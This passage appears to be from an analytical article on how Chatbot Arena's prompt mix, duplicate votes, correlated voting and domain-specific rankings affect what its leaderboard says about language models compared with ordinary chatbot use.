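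Arena's experience suggests that the gap could be considerable, since the votes it draws from one-model chats lean toward coding. People who came to chat apparently asked for more help with code than people who came to compare models. If so, battles may understate how much of the website's ordinary use involves coding, though critics usually suspect that they overstate it. The people who use each mode may also differ, so the mode itself need not be the cause.

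### What people ask in ordinary use

The best-known record of ordinary use is a 2025 OpenAI study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, which covered 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. According to Social Media Today, about 70% of the conversations had nothing to do with work. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up about 77%. The other 23% or so includes programming, so software's share of ChatGPT conversations must be below Arena's 30%.

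OpenAI has since published regular updates under the name Signals. These cover only consumer plans and leave out its coding tool Codex and its products for companies and schools, so they understate use at work, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). A target mix that included those products would probably contain much more code.

Software prompts aren't overrepresented on Arena compared with Claude.ai, whose users are more technical. In the March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, tasks from computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 35% of Claude.ai conversations. These occupations employ about 4% of US workers.

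The latest edition, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, sorts conversations by what Claude produced. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. These figures cover ordinary chats and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, but not Claude Code, a separate coding tool.

| Data | Choices that shaped the mix | Software and technical share | Other large shares |
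|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes, April to July 2025 (Jung and colleagues) | Visiting, asking, voting | About 30%, including AI topics | Math 6% |
| Showdown prompts to September 2025 (Scale AI) | Joining, asking, voting | Coding 12.4% | Reasoning 4.0% |
| HUMAINE conversations (Petrova and colleagues) | Mainly asking | Technical assistance 2.4%, or at most 13.1% with coding | Information seeking 71.5%, personal advice 10.5% |
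| ChatGPT, 2025 study (Social Media Today) | Ordinary use | At most 23% | Practical guidance, seeking information and writing, together 77% |
| Claude.ai, February 2026 (Anthropic) | Ordinary use | Computer and mathematical tasks 35% | |
| Claude chat and Cowork, June 2026 edition (Anthropic) | Ordinary use | Code and technical outputs, about 17% | Explanations 17%, documents 15%, guidance 11% |

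The rows are not directly comparable because each source sorts prompts by a different criterion. Suppose someone asks why a Python loop never ends and gets a paragraph of explanation. This would be a software prompt if sorted by topic, and probably a computer task if sorted by occupation. It would count as coding and debugging in HUMAINE, which has a separate category for technical assistance, and probably as an explanation in Anthropic's June report. These different criteria may be the main reason technical use of Claude is 35% in one row and 17% in another, although the two rows also cover different months and products.

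HUMAINE's 71.5% for "information seeking" also isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's similarly named category, because OpenAI counts practical guidance separately. A question about how to treat a sprained ankle could fit either of OpenAI's categories.

Even on a single platform, the share of prompts counted as coding can depend on how coding is defined. Showdown's technical report put it at 12.4% in September 2025. But the 32,535 coding battles that Gu and colleagues analyzed would be 30% of their 108,176 battle prompts, if they came from the same set. A broader definition of coding seems a likelier explanation than a sudden increase in coding prompts. So we can't conclude from the table alone that Showdown's users ask less about code than Arena's do.

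The comparison between Arena and ChatGPT is more reliable. Even if everything outside ChatGPT's three main topics were software, software's share of ChatGPT use would still be 7 percentage points below Arena's. The comparison with HUMAINE is more reliable still, because the gap is at least 17 points. There is therefore good reason to think Arena's prompts are too technical for a ranking meant for typical consumer use, but no good reason to think so for one meant for people like Claude's users.

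Ordinary use also varies by country. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analyzed conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In the Indian sample, 18.5% of conversations were about work, compared with 27% in OpenAI's global study. Across the four countries, coursework was almost as common as work.

The mix of conversations also varies by day. Anthropic found that personal conversations rise from about 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. Knowing who the users are isn't enough to predict the mix either. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey, but management tasks made up only 4% of Claude sessions, presumably because managers use Claude for many other things. The survey sample wasn't representative of users, but the gap illustrates why what people ask needs separate attention from who they are.

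Conversations on public chat sites can differ from ordinary use even when nobody votes. WildChat is a collection of conversations from a free public chatbot site. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compares WildChat's Australian users with OpenAI's global Signals data. Writing made up a similar share of work conversations in both, at 38% and 40%. Outside work, self-expression accounted for 41% of the WildChat conversations but only 11% of those in Signals. Some of that gap may come from comparing one country with the whole world, but 30 percentage points seems too large for that to explain all of it. A free site probably also attracts different people or encourages them to say different things.

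Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that public conversation datasets lean toward casual use, while Ni and colleagues found the Arena collections too technical. Both can be right, because WildChat contains a lot of self-expression and Arena contains a lot of code. The same dataset can also look casual compared with Claude use and technical compared with ChatGPT use.

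### Languages

Language may matter even more than topic, judging by the separate rankings that Moondra and colleagues fitted.

In January 2024, 77% of Arena's conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, according to LMSYS. The data contained more than 100 other languages, but none reached 2%. Showdown's prompts were more mixed. Scale AI reported 64.8% English, 9.2% Spanish, 3.6% Japanese, 3.4% Portuguese and 2.3% Turkish. Chinese was not among the ten most common languages, so its share was at most 1.2%.

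The difference probably reflects who joined each platform more than what they chose to ask, since most people have only one or two languages to choose from. But someone who usually chats in Hindi might still switch to English on Arena because they expect the models to do better in English, or because the site's instructions are in English.

Grouping questions by topic can hide these differences. Jung and colleagues used English descriptions, which put a Korean question about Python in the same group as an English one. If a model is good at Python in English but writes awkward Korean, its win rate in that group depends on how many of the questions are in Korean.

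Language shares also depend on what the researchers count. OpenAI assigns each ChatGPT user a primary language, the one they use in the most messages. Someone who writes six messages in Hindi and four in English counts as a Hindi user, and the English messages are not counted. LMSYS counted conversations instead. If many people mix English with another language, English will look less common in OpenAI's figures than it would in a count of messages.

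For many readers, however, the mismatch is too large for such details to matter. A company whose customers write only in Turkish needs a target mix that is 100% Turkish. Turkish made up less than 2% of the early Arena data, and even on Showdown it made up only about 2% of prompts.

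## Repeated questions and a prompt mix that changes over time

Many people come to Arena to test the models rather than to get something done. They type "hi" to see what happens, or ask how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a question most models used to get wrong. The person asking already knows the answer. Few people need a chatbot to count letters, so a ranking for everyday use should give such prompts very little weight.

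Votes on the same popular test question tend to agree, so a thousand of them contain less information than a thousand votes on different questions. Test questions also rise and fall in popularity, so the prompt mix can differ from one month to the next.

### How many prompts are new

Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. Arena converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used cosine similarity to find the most similar earlier prompt. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. After reading examples, Arena chose 0.7 as the threshold for treating two prompts as the same question.

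By this test, about 75% of each day's prompts were new, meaning nobody had sent a similar one on an earlier day. The share fell at first, as the stock of old prompts grew, and then settled between 70% and 80%. Fewer than 1% of prompts matched a question in a widely used benchmark, so memorizing those benchmarks gives a model little direct help on Arena.

Two of the three main sources of repeated prompts were greetings and trick questions. Versions of "hi" in various languages made up 2.1% of the data. People ask trick questions, such as the one about "strawberry" or whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, most often when a new model comes out. The share of new prompts dropped sharply in the week of August 8, 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and many of the most common prompts that week were about "strawberry". A new model may therefore collect its first votes on an unusual mix of prompts.

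The third source was people who sent the same prompt to several pairs of models on the same day. When Arena also counted matches from earlier the same day, only 65% of prompts were new. (The write-up gives 65% as the share of repeats too, but that doesn't fit its other figures.) If 35% of prompts were repeats, and 60% of those came from people who had already sent the same prompt that day, then people repeating themselves accounted for about one prompt in five.

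Arena finds repeated questions encouraging, because one person then judges more models on the same question. This does make those models easier to compare, but it also counts that person's question several times in the ranking, giving it more weight than a question asked once.

Many prompts still count as repeats under a stricter test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to models from Cohere, an AI company where several of the researchers worked. Removing duplicates, defined as exact copies or prompts with a similarity above 0.95, cut the data by 20% on average and by 26.5% in March 2025.

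### Votes on greetings and riddles

In the set of 135,634 votes from 2025, Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". The two answers often hardly differed, yet voters picked a winner in 79% of these battles, compared with 72.5% across the whole set.

Jung and colleagues suspect that voters chose arbitrarily between replies to greetings. If so, greetings pull every win rate slightly toward 50%. They make up about 0.7% of the votes, so a model that wins 60% of its other battles would drop to 59.9%. Voters may instead have liked one model's tone or emoji, but if a model won 80% of battles on greetings and 50% of the rest, the greetings would raise its overall win rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

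The same data contained 205 versions of the letter-counting question about "strawberry", or 0.15% of the votes. That is too few to matter much on the overall leaderboard, but it could matter in a narrow category. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 400 clusters averaging about 340 prompts each, so the 205 versions could dominate one cluster, and its ranking would then mostly reflect how well models count letters.

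### What duplicate removal leaves in

Arena introduced its first rule against duplicate prompts in May 2024. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) explains that many first-time users began with a greeting. Arena took the most common 0.1% of prompts, about 1,000, and kept 25 copies of each. This removed 8.6% of the votes, but up to 25,000 votes on those prompts remained.

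In July 2025 Arena announced a stronger version. The software computes a hash of each prompt, a short code that is the same for identical texts, and counts how often each code occurs. For the most common 0.5% of prompts, Arena keeps a limited number of votes and discards the rest, which removes about 10% of all votes.

A hash normally changes when the wording does, so this rule treats "How many r's are in strawberry?" and "Count the r's in strawberry" as different prompts. That may be why the published data contains so many versions of the riddle. A question that one person sends two or three times probably also stays in, because it isn't common enough to reach the top 0.5%.

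Removing duplicates also changes the prompt mix, so it involves a judgment about what the mix should be. Cutting thousands of greetings to 25 is easy to defend, since hardly anyone chooses a model for its greetings. But some prompts are common because many people need the same thing, and a rule based only on frequency treats these the same as prompts that are common because people use them to test models. If thousands of people ask for a simple dinner recipe, a ranking for everyday use should arguably count all of them.

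### What correlated votes cost

The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes that votes are independent. Two votes from the same person often aren't, because someone who likes long answers will tend to favor the longer one every time.

Suppose each person votes $m$ times, and let $r$ be the correlation between two votes from the same person. If a single vote has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of one person's votes has $m$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of that person's average vote:

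$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big(1+(m-1)r\big)$$

The first factor is the variance of an average of $m$ independent votes. The second, $1+(m-1)r$, is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. Dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The confidence interval widens by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect.

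The formula also applies to groups of similar questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses it for prompts that paraphrase one another. With $r = 0.1$, groups of 10 give a design effect of 1.9 and groups of 25 give 3.4. The table applies the same correlation to the earlier example in which A won 51.9% of 10,000 battles against B.

| Votes per person | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval for A's win rate |
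|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10,000 | 50.9% to 52.9% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 5,263 | 50.6% to 53.2% |
| 25 | 3.4 | 2,941 | 50.1% to 53.7% |
| 100 | 10.9 | 917 | 48.7% to 55.1% |

In the last row, 100 people cast all 10,000 votes, which no longer show that A is ahead, even on Arena's own prompts.

Arena's early users cast fewer than three votes each on average. With $r = 0.1$, repeated voting at that rate would widen the intervals by only about 8%. But the formula assumes that everyone votes equally often. If 500 people vote once and one person votes 500 times, the average is about two votes per person, and the formula gives a design effect of 1.1. The actual design effect is about 26, because half of the votes come from a single person.

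Some Arena users vote many times in a row. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 70% of votes in mid-2025 were the first in their session, but that one session had 118 votes. Every vote counted toward the scores.

The effect also depends on $r$, which may be small for votes from one person, since Arena draws new models after each vote. It can be close to 1 when many people put the same question to the same two models. If one model counts the letters in "strawberry" correctly and the other doesn't, nearly everyone will vote the same way. A hundred such votes then provide little more evidence than one about which model is better in general.

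Clustered standard errors allow for correlation without requiring anyone to know $r$. Let $y_i$ be 1 if A won battle $i$ and 0 if it lost, and let $\bar y$ be A's average over all $n$ battles. The calculation adds up each person's deviations from the average before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(y_i - \bar y)\Big)^2$$

Here $g$ is a person, or a question if the votes are grouped by question. Suppose A wins half of all battles, and one person votes for A four times. Each vote deviates from the average by 0.5, so the person's total is 2 and its square is 4. Four independent voters casting one vote each would contribute 4 × 0.25 = 1. A person who splits four votes evenly contributes 0.

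*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) compares the method to a sliding scale. If the votes in each group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as one observation, and if the votes are uncorrelated, the result is the ordinary standard error.

The method needs many groups. *CoArena* (2026), which proposes an arena for AI agents that operate computers, groups votes by judge. In its made-up example, 211 people cast one vote each on five agents. If three people had cast all 211 votes, CoArena would publish no confidence interval.

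When Arena announced its current formula for confidence intervals, it described an adjustment for the weights on battles but none for votes from the same person. The dataset LMArena published in 2025 includes a code for each session, so outsiders can at least group votes by session.

### How the mix has changed

Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. The most recent figures come from battles with Cohere's models, so they may be less typical. But LMArena also found that slightly more than half of its prompts were in English in mid-2025.

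LMArena reported more coding and more hard prompts in 2025, and fewer prompts about math, creative writing and following detailed instructions. Some of this change came from LMArena's switch to a different AI model for labeling prompts. On a test set, the old model put about 1.6 times as many prompts in the instruction-following category as belonged there, and the new one about 0.8 times as many. The reported share of instruction-following prompts would therefore have fallen by about half even if users had kept asking the same things.

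New products can also change what people ask. In August 2025 Google's image generator "nano-banana" brought many visitors to Arena, some of whom asked text-only models for pictures. Arena began to filter out the votes from those chats. Arena's own decisions also change the mix of prompts. In May 2026 it decided to count votes from one-model chats, which brought in more coding prompts.

### How a changing mix can reverse a ranking

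Arena pools votes from different periods, so two models may have faced the same opponent on different mixes of prompts. Suppose A faced a third model, C, when 60% of prompts were about coding, and B faced C later, when only 20% were. A beats C on 60% of coding prompts, and B beats C on 62%. On all other prompts, each beats C half the time.

| Share of coding prompts | A's win rate over C | B's win rate over C |
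|---|---|---|
| 60% (when A met C) | **56.0%** | 57.2% |
| 20% (when B met C) | 52.0% | **52.4%** |

B does better than A in both rows, but the votes contain only the two results in bold, so A scores about 25 rating points higher. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison of totals contradicts the comparisons within groups.

Battles between A and B would partly correct the error, since both would answer the same prompts. But if Arena withdraws A before it adds B, there are no battles between them, and their scores depend on opponents they have in common.

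Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in Arena battles by spring 2025, although its code listed only 47 as retired. This happened to 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of models whose weights anyone can download.

Singh and colleagues also simulated a change in the prompt mix with four imaginary models and two kinds of task. One model won 10% of its battles against a certain rival on the first task and 80% on the second. When they withdrew it before the second task became common, it ranked lower than when it stayed, and the order of the other three models changed too. A swing of 70 percentage points is extreme, so we can't use the simulation to estimate how often this happens on Arena.

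In its reply, Arena promised to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark the retired ones, but it didn't respond to the argument about changing prompts. Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, says a public list now records every model retired from battles. Arena may retire a model when, for example, a newer version exists or several companies offer cheaper and better ones.

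Arena still uses old battles against models that no longer appear on the leaderboard, because those battles help it estimate the strength of the models that do. This reduces random error, but it also makes today's scores depend partly on the mix of prompts users were submitting when the old votes were cast.

### Training on Arena's prompts

A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives the prompts that users send to that model. Arena also gives companies the conversations from tests of their unreleased models. These prompts help predict later ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, and 9% did when near-copies were included.

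To see how much such data could help, they trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in their training data. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

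| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26.4 percentage points, a relative gain of 112%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, stayed about the same or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were specific to Arena and didn't make the model better in general.

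Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a 112% gain on Arena itself. The objection is correct, and the abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* on the NeurIPS website reports the gain as one on ArenaHard. Singh and colleagues chose the test because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a model trained on Arena's data might gain more with the AI judge than with human voters, even if the two usually agree.

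Another possible explanation for the result is that Arena conversations are simply good training for chat, in which case the model would improve on other people's questions too. A multiple-choice test like MMLU would probably not show that improvement. Testing the three versions on chat prompts from a different source would help separate the explanations.

If the gains depend on Arena's particular mix of prompts, training on those prompts worsens the bias in the ranking. Developers with the most Arena data would improve most in the domains that Arena overrepresents.

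## How much rankings change from one domain to another

An unusual prompt mix distorts a ranking only if the models' relative strengths differ between domains. Researchers have tested this by sorting Arena's votes into domains and ranking the models in each. Their results depend partly on how they defined the domains.

### Sorting prompts into domains

The two main studies of Arena's topics both grouped texts with similar embeddings and had a language model name or organize the groups.

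LMSYS compressed each prompt's embedding from 1,536 numbers to five, because clustering works poorly with too many dimensions. The HDBSCAN algorithm then found the 600 clusters mentioned earlier, each a dense region of at least 32 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo labeled each cluster from ten of its prompts.

Jung and colleagues made their 400 clusters with k-means, in which the researcher chooses the number of clusters. They then combined the clusters into 53 mid-level categories, such as "Web Frontend", and 8 broad ones, such as "Software Development".

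Neither 600 nor 400 measures how varied the prompts are. K-means returns a preset number of clusters, so it would return 400 even if every prompt were about Python. HDBSCAN's number isn't preset, but a minimum cluster size below 32 prompts would probably have given more clusters. Both methods also describe only the prompts in the data. If no one asks Arena about drug doses, there will be no cluster for drug doses, and readers won't be able to tell from the number of clusters that the topic is missing.

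To find domains with few or no prompts, researchers need a list of domains from outside the data. When LMArena began sorting prompts by occupation in 2025, it started from the US government's classification of jobs. It dropped some categories, including the military, because they had too few prompts, according to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*.

Finer categories describe the prompts better but leave fewer votes in each. Jung and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 100 to 600. As $k$ grew, the chance that two models' scores would be too close to tell apart rose almost linearly. The table shows how much precision would be lost if their votes were spread evenly over the 53 models and all categories, excluding ties.

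| Level | Categories | Battles per model in each | 95% margin for a 50% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1 | 3,711 | ±2 points |
| Broad | 8 | 464 | ±5 points |
| Mid-level | 53 | 70 | ±12 points |
| Fine | 400 | 9 | ±32 points |

Real categories vary widely in size. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) used the same votes, and its topics ranged from 589 to 37,478 votes, excluding ties. The smallest topic would give each model about 22 battles. These topics were still broad, and the prompts within each one differed.

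### Agreement with the overall ranking

Jung and colleagues ranked the models by win rate in each mid-level category and compared the result with the overall ranking. They used Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The last column of the table gives the typical (root-mean-square) difference in rank that each correlation implies, assuming all 53 models were included.

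| Category | Correlation with overall ranking | Typical difference in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Engineering, Home Maintenance, Server & Storage | Over 0.93 | Under 6 places |
| Simple Queries & Quick Facts | 0.76 | 11 places |
| Web Frontend | 0.70 | 12 places |
| Data Processing & Analysis | 0.60 | 14 places |

The table shows the three highest and three lowest correlations, so those for the other 47 categories lie between 0.76 and 0.93. For most topics, the overall ranking is a fair guide to which models are strong and which are weak.

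Arena's overall ranking is a worse guide to how models rank on web frontends, even though software is one of the domains that supply the most prompts.

The correlation across all 53 models can also be high even if the top models change places, because the weak models are easy to tell from the strong ones. But small changes in rank near the top may not matter much. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) computed scores from Arena votes and found only 19 points between second and eighth place. OpenAI's o3 came second, but its plausible ranks ran from second to seventh.

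Noise lowers all these correlations. Suppose each model's true win rate is the same in every category, and these rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across models. Each measured win rate in an average mid-level category has a standard error of about 6 points, so the correlation with the overall win rate would be about $10/\sqrt{10^2+6^2} = 0.86$ rather than 1. It would fall to 0.60 in a category with about 500 prompts.

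So 0.60 probably exaggerates how much the data-processing ranking differs from the overall one, especially since the lowest of 53 correlations is likely to be low partly by chance. One could check this by drawing random samples of votes, each as large as the data-processing category, and counting how often the rankings they produce have a correlation of 0.60 or lower with the overall ranking.

Jung and colleagues took two precautions. They smoothed the win rates, which works like adding a few imaginary wins and losses to each model's record. With five of each, a model that won all five of its battles would have a smoothed win rate of 10 out of 15, or 67%, instead of 100%. They also repeated the clustering with different values of $k$ and found 86% agreement on which prompts belonged to the most and least unusual categories. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one clustering.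 But every repetition used the same votes, so any chance effects in the votes would have recurred each time.

### Claude on data and MiniMax on math

The largest changes in rank are in data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. A company choosing a model to clean up its spreadsheets would have missed all three if it had considered only the overall top 20.

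Jung and colleagues asked a language model to explain why voters preferred the winning answers. It attributed Claude's wins to correct and precise handling of structured data. This explanation is plausible, but Jung and colleagues did not ask the voters for their reasons.

Other results from Arena suggest that Claude was strong at technical work. In November 2025, LMArena found that Claude models dominated its leaderboards for software and math, while Gemini 2.5 Pro excelled in writing and science, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored highly in medicine. These leaderboards cover broader categories, so their rankings are much less noisy than those for a single mid-level topic.

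The other striking case is minimax-m1, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, which was 19th overall but first in math. It won 138 math battles and lost 30, a win rate of 82%. To find unusual results like this one, Jung and colleagues compared each model's win rate in a category, $p_1$, with its win rate everywhere else, $p_2$:

$$z = \frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

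Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of battles in the two sets, and $p$ is the win rate in both sets combined. $z$ is the difference in standard errors. For minimax-m1 in math, $z$ was more than 8.

A single comparison usually counts as significant when $z$ is above 1.96, because chance alone produces a difference that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time. But 53 models in 53 categories give 2,809 comparisons, so about 140 would pass that test by luck. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm at 5% requires a threshold of about 4.3, and the math result is far above that.

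The same model won 95% of its battles on algebra problems ($z = 5.43$) and 92% on advanced number theory ($z = 4.16$). With 53 models and 400 fine categories, the significance threshold is about $z = 4.7$, so the number theory result would not be convincing by itself. It is more believable because the model did well in math generally.

Minimax-m1 ranked first in voters' math rankings but fourth for accuracy, so it probably owed some of its votes to clear, concise explanations. Jung and colleagues had two AI models check the answers to problems with a definite solution, and kept 2,143 battles in which the checkers agreed. When only one answer was right, voters chose it 74% of the time. When both were right, they still picked a winner 56% of the time.

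### Easy prompts hide differences

The size of the gap between models also varies by domain. The small LMSYS test mentioned earlier compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B (an older open model from Meta) on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The last column converts each win rate into points on Arena's scale.

| Topic | GPT-4's win rate | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|
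| Python game programming | 97% | 585 points |
| C and C++ multi-threading | 87% | 325 points |
| Database queries | 73% | 176 points |
| Poetry | 67% | 120 points |
| Basic Python | 65% | 108 points |
| Wordplay | 58% | 58 points |
| Travel itineraries | 58% | 58 points |
| Film recommendations | 53% | 23 points |

With 30 prompts per topic, a win rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so the middle rows are too close to rank. The difference between games and films is more than four standard errors, so it is almost certainly real.

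GPT-4 and Llama 2 could both suggest a decent film, so the judge had little reason to prefer either. GPT-4's lead also depended on difficulty within a subject. It was far smaller on basic Python than on Python games, and a single "coding" domain would average the two.

Easy prompts therefore shrink the gaps between models' scores on a leaderboard. If half the prompts were about Python games and half about films, GPT-4 would win 75% of battles and lead by 191 points. If only a tenth were about games, it would still rank first, but its lead would fall to 53 points.

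Hard domains can also have more influence than their share of the prompts suggests. Suppose model A wins 80% of its battles against model B on hard coding prompts, which are a fifth of the total, and 45% of the rest. Relative to an even 50%, the coding prompts add 0.2 × 30 = 6 percentage points to A's win rate and the others subtract 0.8 × 5 = 4. A wins 52% overall and ranks higher, although B does better on the other four-fifths of the prompts.

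### Arena's leaderboards by domain

Arena has responded to these differences with separate leaderboards. It assigns prompts to the coding leaderboard with a rule that detects code. In October 2025 it tightened the rule to exclude prompts that only looked like code, for example because they contained formatting marks. It also applied the new rule to old votes, and says the category became smaller but more accurate as a result.

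The hard-prompt leaderboard dates from May 2024. A language model, at first Llama 3 70B, checked each prompt against seven criteria:

- specificity
- domain knowledge
- complexity
- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy
- real-world application

A prompt that meets at least six criteria counts as hard. The label depends only on the prompt, and users' votes still determine the ranking.

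In Li and colleagues' examples, "Hello" meets none of the criteria and "what is cake" meets one. A request for the exact ingredients of a nutrient solution for lettuce meets six, and so does a well-known textbook integral. The criteria therefore identify detailed, technical requests, which are not always the ones that models get wrong.

The choice of prompts still made a visible difference to rankings. Llama 3 8B, a small model, was about level with an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts in general, but fell well behind on the hard ones. The share of prompts labeled hard rose from about 20% in 2024 to about a third by late 2025. Users may have begun to ask harder questions, but LMArena also changed the model that labels the prompts.

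The expert leaderboard, added in November 2025, is stricter and includes only 5.5% of prompts. LMArena says it uses a language model (DeepSeek V3) to estimate from the text of each prompt whether an expert would write it. Arena's help page describes these prompts as coming from "expert contributors", but a student who pastes in an exam question could also be counted as an expert. Most expert prompts also count as hard. The others are usually advanced but not technical, such as a question about communication failures in a railway accident.

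The occupational leaderboards started at the same time. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigns each prompt to one or more of 23 fields, or to none. The eight largest fields, including medicine, business, and law and government, have their own leaderboards. A prompt about a hospital's budget could count in both medicine and business, so these leaderboards share some votes.

The occupational labels describe the question, not the person who asked it, so Arena's medical prompts may come mostly from people outside the health professions, as Showdown's did.

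Arena added finer categories to its other products in 2026. In February it introduced prompt categories for image generation and split its website-building leaderboard into one for single pages and one for larger applications. In September it released an overview page that brings the categories together.

Recent models still rank very differently across leaderboards. In Arena's *March 2026* (2026), a test version of xAI's Grok 4.20 ranked seventh for text and 28th for code. The code leaderboard ranks models on building websites and apps, so this gap reflects a different kind of task as well as a different topic.

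### General and expert prompts

In November 2025, the scores of the top 30 models spanned about 60 points on the overall leaderboard and about 80 on the expert one. Some of the difference could be noise, because scores based on fewer votes vary more. To test this, LMArena drew 20 random samples from all votes, each the size of the expert set, and did the same with votes on hard prompts. The average range was 56 points for all prompts, 66 for hard prompts and 84 for expert prompts, so having fewer votes doesn't fully explain the larger range on expert prompts.

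A month later, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared general and expert scores for 139 models, using data from December 1, 2025. It defined a model's "expert advantage" as its expert score minus its general score. Forty-two of the models were "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer.

| Models | Expert advantage |
|---|---|
| Thinking models (median of 42) | +15 |
| Other models (median of 97) | −9 |
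| Claude Opus 4.5, without thinking | +85 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking | +52 |
| o1-preview, with thinking | −11 |
| Grok 4.1 | −25 |
| GPT-4o versions | −29 to −39 |

Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were almost level on general prompts, at 1460 and 1465, but on expert prompts Opus scored 1545 and Grok 1440. Opus's expected win rate against Grok was therefore 49% on general prompts and 65% on expert prompts.

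Each leaderboard's zero point is arbitrary, so the plus and minus signs mean less than they seem to. The choice of zero doesn't affect the 24-point difference between the two medians.

Part of that difference could also come from the wider range of expert scores. If expert prompts stretch every gap by half, a model that leads by 40 points on general prompts will lead by 60 on expert prompts, even if its strengths are the same on both. Thinking models would gain from this if they already had higher general scores. Stretching can't explain the result for Opus and Grok, because their general scores were almost equal.

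The +85 is probably too high. Opus 4.5 had joined the text leaderboard on November 26, five days before the date of the data, and few of its votes would have been on expert prompts. In the November expert ranking, another recent Claude model had a margin of error of ±36 points. The +85 is also the largest of 139 differences, so chance probably contributed to it. Even so, an advantage half as large would have put Opus well ahead of Grok on expert prompts.

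### Which differences are clear

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, tested which changes in rank are too large to be noise. They used ten models and ten labels from Arena's data, made up of the seven criteria for hard prompts plus code, creative writing and math. Model $i$'s score depends on the prompt's labels:

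$$\theta_i(x) = \beta_{0i} + x^{\top}\beta_i$$

Here $x$ is a list of ten zeros and ones that records which labels apply to a prompt. The term $\beta_{0i}$ is the model's score on a prompt with no labels, and $\beta_i$ lists how much each label adds to or subtracts from that score.

They calculated a confidence interval for the difference in score between each pair of models, then used these intervals to work out each model's range of possible ranks. The table shows the estimated ranks of five models on prompts with a single label, with the range of possible ranks in brackets.

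| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–7) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1) | 2 (1–7) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 1 (1–7) |
| Mistral Small | 7 (4–9) | 2 (1–7) | 6 (2–10) | 6 (1–8) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10) | 8 (2–10) | 9 (7–10) |

Most of the ranges are wide. Mistral Small is second for creativity and seventh for code, but its ranges overlap, so its true rank may be the same in both. In math, there isn't enough data to tell which of the top six models is best.

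A few differences between domains are clear. Qwen-Max is among the top four for code and no better than sixth for specificity. Grok-4 was last of the ten models on complex coding prompts, which combine six labels, and first on creative prompts. Its range contained only one rank in both cases.

These results assume that the effects of labels add up. Few real prompts have only the specificity label, so the specificity column is partly an extrapolation. Each range has a 5% chance of error, so about five of the 100 ranges in the full results could be wrong.

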